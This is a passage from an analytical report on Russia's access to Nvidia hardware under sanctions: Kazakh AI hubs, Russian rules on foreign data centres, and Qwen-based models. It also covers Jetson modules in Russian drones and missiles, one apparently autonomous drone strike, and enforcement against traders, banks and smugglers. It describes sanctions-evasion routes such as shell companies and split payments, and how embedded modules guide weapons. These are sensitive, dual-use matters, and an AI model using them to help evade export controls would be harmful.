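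The next project, a $2 billion "Sovereign AI Hub", is much larger. Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group listed on Nasdaq, signed an agreement with Kazakhstan's government in November 2025 to develop it. *Collaborative Effort to Advance Central Asia's AI Infrastructure*, the announcement from Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, describes a phased plan based on Nvidia hardware. Stan (2026) reports in *Freedom Holding plans a $2bn Kazakhstan AI hub* that the site is to have 100 megawatts of power and that Freedom will run it and finance most of it.

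President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in Astana in October 2026. During the visit, Freedom's chief executive, Timur Turlov, said the company was already ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators for its first cluster. At eight accelerators per server, the cluster would have up to 2,400 B300s and about three times the combined 16-bit speed of Russia's six pre-war AI machines. It would need only about four of the site's 100 megawatts, leaving power for many more accelerators.

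Freedom plans to open a GPU cluster to businesses and developers as a public cloud in 2027. Turlov said demand was already twice the capacity of the hub's first stage, and the company said major prospective clients were willing to lease capacity for five years. It didn't name them, and nothing suggests they are Russian.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* (2026) describes plans to install Vera Rubin systems, the Nvidia generation after the B300. The Kazakh Prime Minister's office has announced a $10 billion package of agreements with Nvidia and the data-centre company Firebird.

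Russia's involvement became public on 26 November, when Tokayev attended Sber's AI conference in Moscow. He told Vladimir Putin that Sber and Yandex were welcome in Kazakhstan and could rely on his government's help, AsiaOne reports. Yandex already has a large business there, and Tokayev called it the country's biggest employer, presumably counting its couriers and taxi drivers. Sber, by contrast, sold its Kazakh bank to a state holding company in 2022 because of American sanctions.

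The invitation concerned the Kazakh market in general. Neither Sber nor Yandex has announced a contract for computing power in Kazakhstan or said publicly whether it will move services abroad. The newspaper Kommersant reported, citing unnamed sources, that Sber's chief executive, German Gref, who was born in Soviet Kazakhstan, regularly discusses AI with Tokayev. Sber did not comment. The talks could equally be about renting accelerators or selling Sber's GigaChat models to the Kazakh government.

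American law gives Freedom strong reasons to turn Sber away. Freedom's parent company is incorporated in Nevada, so it has to obey the American blocking sanctions on Sber. Its Kazakh subsidiaries are legally separate, but the parent may not approve or assist a deal that it couldn't make itself. Turlov also gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties to the country, and a deal with Sber would put that separation at risk.

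Like other Kazakh buyers, Freedom needs an American licence to import the B300s. A licence can restrict who uses the hardware as well as who owns it. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne doesn't mention any assurance from Kazakhstan to the United States about Russian customers. If Washington has asked for one, it is most likely in the licence conditions, which BIS doesn't normally publish.

A smaller Kazakh data centre with no American parent would face less risk in renting to Russian customers, and a Russian company that isn't under blocking sanctions would be a less risky customer than Sber. Such rentals could already be happening without any public record. They would suit a company that needs a few dozen accelerators for a month better than one that wants to train a leading model.

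### Russia's own restrictions on foreign data centres

Russian companies also need their own government's permission for some uses of foreign computing. A decree that Putin signed around the start of November 2026 allows them to use data centres abroad temporarily to keep Russian online services running. According to *10% российских ЦОДов уйдут в резерв* (Antipov, 2026), a government subcommission has to approve the move, with the agreement of the FSB.

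The decree is mainly about emergencies. In October drones damaged Yandex data centres in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir, and two of the three sites had to shut down completely. A shortage of spare capacity made recovery harder, and internet companies had already asked for permission to keep backups in friendly countries. The decree also requires privately owned Russian data centres to reserve 10% of their space and computing power, which the state can claim at a day's notice. The decree could make foreign accelerators easier to use, but the government still has to write the detailed rules, and the decree does not specifically mention training AI models.

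Personal data law is a separate obstacle to using computing power abroad. Since July 2025, Russian law has generally forbidden companies to use databases abroad when they collect Russians' personal data. Companies can send copies abroad under certain conditions, but must keep the data in Russian databases. Training a model on public web text in Almaty therefore raises fewer problems than running a bank's customer service model there, because every customer conversation may contain names and account details.

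### Starting from Qwen

An open-weight model avoids much of this difficulty, because a company can download the parameters once and run them on its own servers in Russia. T-Bank, a large online bank formerly called Tinkoff, has built its language models on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The bank says this saves up to 90% compared with training a model from scratch. Yandex said in 2025 that it had also used a Qwen model as the starting point for training YandexGPT 5 Pro.

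T-Bank built T-pro 2.0 from a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters. It changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because the original cut Russian words into too many pieces. With fewer tokens per sentence, the model needs less computation to produce the same answer. The bank then trained the model further on instructions and reasoning problems, many of them in Russian, and on examples of good and bad answers.

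Continuing to train an existing model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, so the 6*ND* formula gives 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version. All six of Russia's pre-war AI machines, working together perfectly at 40% of their peak speed, would have needed about four months to do this. If a Russian company continued the training on another 100 billion tokens, it would need 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% as much, and a single server with eight H100s could do it in about ten weeks.

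The saving in this example is over 99%, well above T-Bank's figure. The bank may have compared its costs with those of a training run smaller than Alibaba's, which would be more realistic for a Russian bank. It also has to pay for engineers, data, testing and failed experiments whichever model it starts from. The bank's own estimate of "up to 90%" is quite plausible.

### The computing that remains

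A model built on Qwen takes as much computing power to run as another model of the same size. The 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, so it fits on one H100 but leaves little memory for users' conversations. Processing each token takes about 64 billion FLOP. A bank's assistant that handled ten million conversations a day, with 5,000 tokens in each, including the customer's messages and the bank's instructions, would need 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. That would occupy about 12 eight-H100 servers around the clock at 40% of their peak speed.

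The real number would be higher, because customers don't spread their questions evenly over the day and accelerators often sit idle until data arrives from memory. Even on these favourable assumptions, the service uses as much computing every six days as the whole adaptation did. Models that reason at length before answering use even more computing. A successful product built on a free model can therefore increase a company's demand for accelerators.

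Model size is another constraint. The largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters, which take up a terabyte at one byte each. An eight-H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, so a company needs at least two such servers to run one copy, or has to compress the parameters further and accept some loss of quality. A small Russian firm with a few gaming cards can download such a model but can't run it at a useful speed.

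### Revocable access and models trained at home

A cloud provider can close an account within minutes, and the customer loses any work it hasn't copied elsewhere. Alibaba cannot cut off access in this way to a model that T-Bank has already downloaded. Alibaba released the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and is irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms. But Alibaba can stop publishing new models at any time, and it did not release the parameters of its largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-Max.

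A foreign model also reflects its developer's choices. Chinese developers must follow their government's rules on political content, and further training can change a model's answers without removing everything it learned earlier. Nobody can yet rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting a model's billions of parameters. This risk may be acceptable for an assistant that explains bank fees, but it is more serious in a ministry.

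Russian leaders want their own models for such uses. At Sber's conference in November 2025, Putin called domestic generative AI a matter of national sovereignty and warned against critical dependence on foreign systems. A Qwen model with extra Russian training only partly meets this demand, because Alibaba chose the original data and did nearly all the computing. Repeating Alibaba's training run in Russia would take a thousand H100s more than six months, not counting failed attempts.

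## Military uses of imported Nvidia hardware

There is strong evidence that Russian weapons contain Nvidia modules, the best-documented military use of the company's hardware in Russia. Since June 2025, Ukrainian specialists have reported finding the Jetson Orin, an embedded module for robots and cameras, in three types of drone and a cruise missile. News reports often group these finds with the trade in H100 servers as "Nvidia chips", although the hardware has different uses. A module works alone inside a single weapon, while an accelerator such as the H100 stays on the ground, where a military laboratory could use it to simulate designs or train models. There is much weaker evidence that military laboratories have accelerators.

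### Modules recovered from weapons

Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, the country's military intelligence agency, keeps a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. In November 2026, nine of its 6,377 component records were for Nvidia parts, according to Jackson (2026) in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*. These records cover the first three weapons below and several older drones, including the Lancet. The evidence for the fourth weapon comes from *The New York Times*.

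| Weapon | Nvidia hardware | Date published | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin inside a Chinese minicomputer | 9 June 2025 | Ukrainian intelligence's analysis of the parts |
| Shahed-136 attack drone, version MS001 | Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit | 27 June 2025 | Database entry with photograph |
| S-71M Monochrome cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX, 16 GB | 12 August 2026 | Photograph and markings on the module |
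| Molniya attack drone | Jetson Orin | 24 August 2026 | Reporters' photographs of two wrecks; Nvidia confirmed the product |

Jackson points out that nine records do not mean nine weapons. One record can stand for a part that Russia puts in every drone of a given type or for a part that investigators found only once. The database therefore shows which weapons have contained Nvidia hardware, but not how many modules Russia has used.

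War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) lists an Nvidia developer kit in the Shahed, an Iranian drone design that Russia also builds. Nvidia sells the kit as a ready-to-use set for people learning to program the module. A factory making drones in large numbers would normally buy bare modules, so this drone may come from an early or small series.

The missile is the most advanced of the four weapons. It has a range of 300 km and a 250 kg warhead, and Russia launches it from Su-57 fighters or S-70 combat drones. *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* (Leong, 2026) matches the marking TE980M-A1 to the 16-gigabyte Orin NX. Other markings show that the module was made in March 2025, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The module therefore cannot be left over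 from when Nvidia sold openly in Russia.

OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* reports that the missile contained 35 components that should be under export control. The original announcement, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026), instead describes 35 newly published parts from several weapons, including a camera from a jet-powered drone and pieces of a Kinzhal missile's homing system.

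### What a module adds to a weapon

Many attack drones navigate by satellite or by radio contact with a pilot, and an opponent can jam both. A module lets the drone rely on its camera instead. The module can keep the drone on course by comparing the ground below with stored images. Near the end of the flight, it can keep the drone pointed at an object the pilot has already chosen, even if the radio link fails. By August 2026, this last-stage lock was the only form of machine vision that Russia and Ukraine had used on a large scale, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* investigation. Both countries are also testing systems that choose the object themselves.

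Recognising objects takes little computing power by data-centre standards. A small recognition model needs roughly 10 billion operations per image, or 0.3 trillion per second for a camera that takes 30 images a second. The cheapest current Orin can do about 33 trillion per second. The extra capacity helps with larger models and sharper images, but a much weaker chip could handle basic recognition. Jackson cites customs data from C4ADS showing that Nvidia goods sent to Russia from Hong Kong in late 2023 included the Jetson TX2, a module introduced in 2017. Ukraine had already found that kind of hardware in drones.

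### How independently the weapons choose targets

The strongest evidence of a Russian weapon choosing its own target comes from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing AI-guided Molniya drones there since May 2026. On 6 July, one of these drones exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system killing civilians.

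Ukrainian investigators believe that the operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that its software then picked out a particular object there, probably propane tanks. Before reaching them, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. On this account, the software did not select the three people killed in the explosion.

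Several kinds of evidence support the claim of autonomy:

- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air defence detected no radio signals from any of them.
- The recovered modules had no encryption, so specialists could read the stored images of the terrain.
- The specialists say that the code on the modules also listed the types of object that the software had learned to recognise and attack.

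The missing antennas and radio silence show that nobody was steering the drones, but not that software chose the targets, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no radio link either. The claim that software chose them depends mainly on the code, and the public account of the code comes from Ukrainian experts and officials. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, but Meduza notes that their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

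Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to foreign parts in Russian weapons, but its account may still be accurate. According to Jackson, the fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence against the reporting but withheld a rating because it lacked primary evidence, such as confirmation from Russian forces. The claim that Russia has tested drones that choose their own targets seems well supported. This particular drone probably did so too, though that is harder to verify.

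For the other weapons, autonomy is less certain. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine says only that the module in the S-71M "may indicate" the use of AI. Some news reports go further, saying the missile can circle over an area and pick out targets. Its design may allow this, but the module's presence does not prove it, because the same computer could also handle navigation or follow a target chosen before launch.

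The V2U drone has a two-way mobile-network link, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), so an operator may be able to intervene. But Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the drone can identify and select targets by itself. Both reports could be true if the drone switches to its own software when it has no connection.

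### Why modules are harder to control than servers

The table compares two of the modules from these weapons with an H100. The H100's price includes its share of the cost of the servers that went through India, and most of the other figures are Nvidia's own ratings.

| | Jetson Orin Nano kit | Jetson Orin NX, 16 GB | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate price | $249 | Several hundred dollars | $34,000 |
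| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 33 | 79 | 2,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 8 | 16 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 102 | 102 | 3,350 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 25 | 40 | 700 |

Leong gives the Orin NX a speed of 157 trillion operations per second, twice the figure in the table. Nvidia's headline rating assumes that half the numbers in a model are zeros that the chip can skip, and the table excludes this speedup for all three products.

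An H100 is about 25 times as fast as an Orin NX and 60 times as fast as an Orin Nano, but it costs as much as 137 Nano kits, so the kits offer more computation per dollar. They would make a poor training cluster, but a drone maker does not need one and can put each module it receives into a weapon, even if no more arrive.

The Nvidia module measures 69.6 by 45 mm, smaller than a bank card, according to *Drones autónomos Nvidia IA* (Blanco, 2026). A suitcase could hold enough modules for a hundred drones. The buyer does not need a building with cooling and several megawatts of power, and needs no spare parts because an attack drone flies only once.

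A distributor can justify spending a day investigating a buyer of $5 million of servers, but not a buyer of a $249 Jetson kit. Small orders for Jetson modules also do not look suspicious, because schools, factories and researchers buy them for ordinary work. The modules also pass through many companies. The computer in the V2U is an A203, which the Chinese company Leetop makes with an Nvidia module inside, and a customs declaration for it may well name only Leetop.

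Export rules add to the difficulty. The 2022 ban on exports to Russia covers both AI accelerators and hardware that can run AI models locally. *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026) describes only the accelerators as export-controlled, which is roughly right for most other countries. An Orin NX has a total processing performance of about 630, far below the AI chip threshold, so a civilian dealer in China or the United Arab Emirates can usually buy one without a licence.

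### Nvidia's position and Zelensky's appeal

Nvidia confirmed to *The New York Times* that the photographs from the Molniya drones showed its Jetson Orin. The company says it does not sell the product in Russia or intend it for military use, and describes it as a consumer product for students, developers and start-ups. In its statement about the S-71M, Nvidia said that used Jetsons were available from many resellers and that "we cannot track products after they are sold". It promised to act if it found a customer violating American export controls.

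The statement is plausible, but it leaves out what Nvidia may be able to learn from a recovered module's serial number. The module in the S-71M was at most 17 months old when Ukraine announced the find. It could have had a previous owner by then, but it seems at least as likely that a dealer sold it new.

President Volodymyr Zelensky appealed to Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a December 2026 interview with the American channel Newsmax. He said the company should stop the supply of chips for Russian missiles if it could, according to NEWSru.co.il. He also argued that a manufacturer that can control how its components are used is responsible for that use, the Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні reports.

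Nvidia and Zelensky disagree mainly about how much control a manufacturer has. A Jetson works without an internet connection, so Nvidia cannot simply switch off one inside a drone. Nvidia has more influence before the sale, when it can choose its distributors and require them to question large or repeated orders. Such checks could make it harder to supply a production line but would probably do little to stop someone from buying a few modules second-hand for testing.

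### Accelerators for design, simulation and training

A weapons laboratory could use data-centre accelerators to simulate an explosion or the airflow around a missile. These calculations often need 64-bit numbers, which the A100 and H100 handle well and Jetson modules handle very slowly. An army could also use accelerators to search satellite images or to train the recognition models that run on its drones.

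Training those models does not require a large cluster, however. A model that needs 10 billion operations to examine an image needs about 30 billion to train on it, so going through 100,000 images 100 times would take 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. One H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed could finish in about a quarter of an hour, and a good gaming card in an afternoon. Collecting and labelling the images is likely to be a bigger task. AI-guided drones are therefore not evidence that their makers have H100 clusters.

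Reports that Russia's military has such clusters are mostly indirect. An investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus described shipments of H100s and H200s to Russia through China and a network of shell companies. RBC-Ukraine, which summarises the investigation, says only that the chips could have served military needs. 24 Канал's *Росія закупила чипи на 100 мільйонів євро в обхід санкцій* (2026) attributes a longer list of military uses to Yle, including missile production and satellite reconnaissance, but Yle's customs records do not trace the goods to any weapon. The final users of the servers from India are also unknown. The 16 H100s in Dubna are at a nuclear research institute, which is an international physics centre rather than a weapons laboratory.

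### The Sarov documents

On 7 December 2026, InformNapalm, a Ukrainian-led group of volunteer investigators, published documents about RFNC-VNIIEF, the federal nuclear centre in the closed city of Sarov that helps to develop Russia's nuclear weapons. The group's *NVIDIA technology for Russia’s nuclear weapons complex* (2026) reports that sellers had offered the centre Nvidia technology. The centre has been under EU sanctions since December 2022 and American sanctions since February 2023, according to Developpez.com's *Des documents divulgués établissent un lien entre les puces Nvidia*.

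BlackSeaNews' *Російський ядерний центр намагався закупити компоненти NVIDIA попри санкції* (2026) reports three commercial offers for the Jetson Orin NX from two Russian companies, VPK and Rustekhsnab, made in September 2025, February 2026 and June 2026. The Jetson Orin NX is an embedded module of the kind in the S-71M, not a supercomputer accelerator.

The listed prices range from 228,000 to 267,500 roubles, or roughly $3,000. If that is the price of one module, the sellers were charging several times what a buyer elsewhere would pay. Accessories such as a carrier board could explain part of the difference, and intermediaries' margins could explain the rest.

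Outsiders can do little to check the documents. InformNapalm says they came from its own human sources, as 24 Канал reports, and it cannot identify those people without putting them at risk. Company registers could show whether the sellers exist, but not whether they sent these offers. Confirmation would have to come from the sellers, the nuclear centre or a matching record such as a contract or payment. InformNapalm's open opposition to the Russian government is a reason for caution. The modest content of the papers counts slightly in their favour, because someone inventing a scandal about nuclear weapons could have chosen more impressive hardware.

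Even if the documents are genuine, they do not show that anything was delivered. A headline in the Ukrainian magazine Фокус says that Nvidia chips were supplied to Sarov, but the article describes commercial offers. The BlackSeaNews headline says that the centre tried to buy the modules. That is possible, since three offers over nine months suggest that somebody there had asked for prices, but companies also send unsolicited offers.

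All three offers listed the modules alongside many drone components, which would suit a team that builds or studies drones much better than one that simulates warheads.

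## Enforcement and its effect on supply

Sanctions on a final user have little effect if another company does the buying. Russian dealers reportedly offered Nvidia modules to the nuclear centre in Sarov when it had been under American sanctions for more than two years. Western governments therefore aim much of their enforcement at the traders and banks that handle such purchases. AI servers have become much more expensive in Russia than in the United States, probably mainly because of enforcement. Enforcement has probably also reduced the number of servers reaching Russia, but the most widely quoted figures for the decline come from a software company with no obvious way of counting them.

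### Blacklisting traders

The two American blacklists are the simplest instruments because neither depends on a court. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies go on the Entity List. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company goods that fall under American controls.

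OFAC, which runs the Treasury's blacklist, may base a decision to list a company on trade records, bank data and classified intelligence. The company gets no warning before it is listed. It can ask OFAC to reverse the decision or challenge it in court, but American courts usually defer to OFAC on such decisions.

Building a case still takes time, and a company can keep trading until officials publish its name. The Treasury sanctioned the Indian company Shreya 25 months after its first recorded shipment of computer hardware to Russia, and about two months after the last server shipment in Bloomberg's data. American or EU officials eventually listed about a quarter of the suppliers in Yle's records.

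A trader can register a new company in Hong Kong within days, while officials may need months to find out what it does. In June 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by adding eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List. Many shell companies share an office, so listing its address also covers companies registered there later, although a trader can still move to another building.

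Blacklisting hurts an established business such as Shreya, which needs banks and foreign suppliers for its medicines. It does much less harm to a company set up for a single order.

### Pressure on banks

In December 2023 President Biden authorised the Treasury to penalise foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military-industrial base, even if the transactions involve no dollars or Americans. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of that base to cover nearly everyone under its main Russian sanctions, including Sber and VTB. A foreign bank that handles such transactions can lose its accounts with American banks, and therefore its ability to make dollar payments.

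This threat works faster than a blacklist because banks respond before anyone investigates them. Chinese banks began delaying and refusing Russian payments in early 2024. The Treasury has seldom needed to carry out the threat, though in January 2025 it sanctioned Keremet Bank of Kyrgyzstan for helping Promsvyazbank, which had lent to Shreya, evade sanctions. The EU banned dealings with two small Chinese banks in July 2025.

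A large bank will usually give up its Russian customers to protect its dollar business. A small regional bank with no dollar business has less to lose, and payment agents can split a transfer or route it through several countries for a fee. All 1,111 of Shreya's servers reached Russia after the December 2023 order, so it was evidently still possible to pay for them.

### Duties on European sellers

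The EU relies more heavily on exporters to police their own customers. Besides the contract clause that forbids re-export to Russia, EU law requires companies that sell common high priority goods to assess the risk of diversion and document their procedures for managing it. *Finnish sanctions authorities remind companies of the importance of sanctions*, a letter to businesses from the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, explains these duties. It also recommends using the clause with subsidiaries and distributors outside the EU, and warns that managers can be personally liable for violations.

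According to the letter, Russian buyers are also increasingly using "Ex Works" terms, under which the buyer collects the goods from the seller's premises and arranges the transport. The Finnish authorities see this as a sign that Russian procurement networks are taking control of supply chains. A buyer from outside the EU can also name the seller as the exporter on the customs declaration, so the paperwork carries the name of a reputable company that does not know where the goods are going.

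The re-export clause binds only the seller's own customer. If a Finnish distributor sells servers to a dealer in Dubai, and the dealer sells them to a second company that sends them to Moscow, the distributor has no contract with the second company. It can take action against the dealer, but first it has to discover what happened, which could take years or require a leaked customs record.

### Prosecutions and penalties

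Prosecutors need much stronger evidence than the officials who compile blacklists, because they generally have to prove that the defendant knew the sale was illegal. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, Fortune, 2026) describes an American case built on the suspects' own messages. Authorities accuse three people of ordering 750 servers for $170 million, most of them with restricted Nvidia chips, and of inventing users in Thailand to hide Chinese buyers. The three allegedly began working together in May 2023, and the arrests came in March 2026. By then, one company's compliance checks had long since stopped the order.

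Most of the best-known American cases involve China. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology, all of it in Chinese cases. More than four-fifths of this, at least $347 million, was for chipmaking equipment and design technology. The table adds two Russian cases for comparison.

| Case | Destination | Goods | Outcome or status |
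|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | China | $126 million of chipmaking equipment | $252 million penalty, February 2026 |
| Cadence | China | Chip design technology | Plea agreement and at least $95 million in payments, July 2025 |
| Front company in Florida | China | 400 A100 accelerators | Criminal prosecution |
| Supermicro's co-founder | China | Servers in an alleged $2.5 billion scheme | Arrested in March 2026; pleaded not guilty |
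| Trading network in Brooklyn | Russia | More than $7 million of electronic components | Guilty pleas in 2024 |
| Haas Automation | Russia and China | Machine tool parts | About $2.5 million in penalties, January 2025 |

Applied Materials paid a penalty of twice the value of its shipments, the most the law allows. A penalty that large can change how a large American manufacturer treats its customers, but it has little effect on a Hong Kong trading company with no assets in the United States. The charges against Luminor's chief executive in Finland are unusual because they involve both Nvidia chips and Russia.

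According to Gerut, Congress approved an extra $44 million for BIS to combat illicit technology exports, and the Trump administration has requested a budget of $450 million for fiscal 2027. The request includes 1,077 posts in all, enough to double the number of people working on export controls. The plans include export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. But David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates who handles such cases, said the top priority was "anything with a China nexus" and that most investigations took years. In February 2025, the Justice Department disbanded KleptoCapture, its task force for enforcing the Russian sanctions.

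The campaign against Chinese smuggling may still affect Russian buyers, because they use some of the same dealers and warehouses. Runli Tech's warning to its Russian-speaking customers about Malaysia, for example, followed a rule aimed mainly at China.

Ukrainian civilians have sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser in Texas over injuries from Russian weapons that contained American components. The companies argue that they did not make the sales themselves. If the plaintiffs won, manufacturers would have a financial reason to investigate their customers' customers, which export law only partly requires.

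### Chips that report their location

Every enforcement measure so far depends on someone noticing that a chip has gone missing. The Chip Security Act, one of several export-control bills before Congress in May 2026, would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was not at its licensed location.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The round trip to Moscow would take at least 80 milliseconds. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby,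 because the owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner.

A slow reply is harder to interpret because an ordinary network fault could cause it. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline. BIS would then know only that a chip sold to a particular Malaysian company had stopped responding, but that would identify the first buyer within weeks, whereas investigators now often never find out who the first buyer was. The chip would keep working in Russia unless the law also required a way to disable it.

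Location checks would not affect accelerators already in Russia that lack the feature, or the embedded modules in drones, which are too slow to count as advanced chips. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed location software for its data-centre chips, but customers can choose whether to install it.

### Kodik's figures

The number of GPU servers reaching Russia by parallel import fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and delivery times rose from two months to six. These figures come from the company Kodik and appear in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (27 November 2026). They imply a drop in servers of at least 95%, since the smallest possible fall would be from 2,000 to 99.

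Kodik is probably a software developer. CNews' company catalogue lists it under the name Architech AI, and an organisation called Kodik AI publishes a code editor with AI features on GitHub. These are very likely the same company, though nothing confirms it. A company like that buys or rents GPU servers, but it can't see the whole country's imports. It is unclear how Kodik counted, but it may have asked its suppliers or bought trade data.

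It also has an interest in the subject, since a developer can cite a shortage when it raises prices or asks the government for help. CNews tagged the item "Oberon", which is also the name of a Russian IT company that supplies servers. A supplier could benefit from a report that the old channels are closing, especially if it can offer a new one.

Shreya alone sent 1,111 servers in five months, so a national total of a few thousand for 2024 is believable. Shreya may have accounted for a large part of that total, and losing this exporter could explain much of the fall.

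The 2026 figure is harder to check. Yle's total covers the whole period since February 2022, so it doesn't show whether there was a drop after 2024. Runli Tech advertised 80 B300 servers in a single post in October 2026. Those servers would make up most or all of Kodik's total for the year if they reached Russia, but dealers may be offering many servers and delivering few.

Figures for the wider Russian server market are a poor measure of the supply of GPU servers. CNews reported in July 2026 that server sales had risen 30% in a year to 180 billion roubles, while the number of servers sold stayed the same. Most servers have no accelerators, so imports of GPU servers could fall by thousands without much effect on the number sold.

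### What prices show

Prices are better evidence than Kodik's count. Oleg Lyubimov, the head of the Russian cloud provider Selectel, said in October 2026 that a server with Nvidia accelerators for modern AI models cost at least $1 million in Russia, compared with $450,000–500,000 in the United States. Antipov reports that Lyubimov blamed Nvidia, which he said had tightened its export checks in the middle of the year and begun watching deliveries more closely. Lyubimov said such servers could still reach Russia, but that getting around the restrictions now cost more.

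Part of the gap may be tax. If the Russian price includes value-added tax at 22%, the server costs about $820,000 before tax, which is 64–82% more than in the United States. Shreya's servers crossed the border in 2024 at about $270,000 each, close to what lawful buyers were paying. That price excludes the Russian importer's margin, so the comparison isn't exact, but the extra cost to Russian buyers has probably risen a lot since then.

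Lyubimov has a commercial interest too, since Selectel rents out servers and he told the same conference that renting was now better value than buying. However, his company has to buy the hardware, so he should know what it costs. Sergei Belov of Reg.Oblako, another cloud provider, gave a lower figure for the rise in GPU prices, roughly a doubling in a year, and mentioned difficult logistics and longer delivery times.

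Much of the rise in ordinary server prices comes from more expensive memory rather than sanctions. Lyubimov said that memory modules, which had made up 20–25% of a server's cost, had become five to seven times as expensive in a year. This alone would have multiplied the price of a server by 1.8 to 2.5. He said server prices had in fact slightly more than doubled. Other estimates are lower, perhaps because they cover different machines and months. CNews, for example, reported in August that prices had risen by a quarter in six months. American buyers also pay the higher memory prices, so the difference between Russian and American prices is a better measure of what sanctions add than the rise in Russian prices.

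### Why imports may have fallen

Nvidia's tighter checks are consistent with the price gap, but they began only in mid-2026. Other enforcement started earlier, with the sanctions on Shreya in October 2024 and Malaysia's export permit requirement in July 2025. The American licence requirement for Malaysia came eight days before Kodik's figures appeared, too late to have affected them much.

The Russian government may have caused some of the fall itself. In May 2026 the industry ministry removed about twenty computer brands from the list of permitted parallel imports, apparently to help domestic manufacturers. Data centres suffered most, according to ServerNews' *Власти России собираются упростить импорт IT-оборудования для ЦОД* (2026). CNews linked the removals to a shortage of memory and other equipment, and by October officials were working on exemptions. A GPU server needs memory and drives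 as well as accelerators, so one missing part can delay the whole server.

The order also complicates Kodik's comparison, because Kodik counted parallel imports. Once the ministry takes a brand off the list, importing its products without the owner's consent no longer qualifies as a permitted parallel import. Some servers could therefore have still reached Russia but no longer been counted as parallel imports.

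Worldwide demand is another plausible cause. CNews' *«Гигант — Компьютерные системы»: GPU-серверы становятся дефицитом из-за спроса на ИИ* (2026) reports a Russian vendor's claim that demand for AI infrastructure has begun to exceed the supply of GPU servers. The vendor sells such equipment and so has a reason to encourage early orders, but the shortage is real in other countries too. When manufacturers can't fill all their orders, a Russian buyer working through an intermediary is likely to be among the last supplied. A shortage could easily lengthen delivery times, but it is unlikely to explain a 95% drop on its own.

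Payment problems are less convincing as the main cause, because they were already serious in 2024, when Shreya's servers reached Russia. They add fees and delays, and probably stop smaller buyers more often than large ones.

Interest rates explain even less. The Russian central bank's key rate was 16% for most of the time that Shreya's servers were arriving. It later peaked at 21% but was back at 16% by the end of 2025. High rates do make long deliveries more expensive. A company that pays $1 million in advance and waits six months loses about $80,000 in interest at 16% a year. It would have lost about $7,000 on a $270,000 server that took two months to arrive.

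Finally, the trade may have continued without appearing in import records. This seems to have happened with ordinary processors in 2024, when, according to TechSpot, recorded imports collapsed while Rikor said its purchases had risen by roughly 30%. Sellers of AI servers have at least as much reason to hide their trade. If Kodik asked only suppliers who import openly, it would have missed any who had stopped doing so.

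But concealment alone would not explain a Russian price so far above the American one, unless concealment had become very expensive. Most likely, enforcement reduced supply from 2024 to 2026, the world shortage and Russia's own import order made matters worse, and the true fall was smaller than in Kodik's figures.

### Whether the controls work

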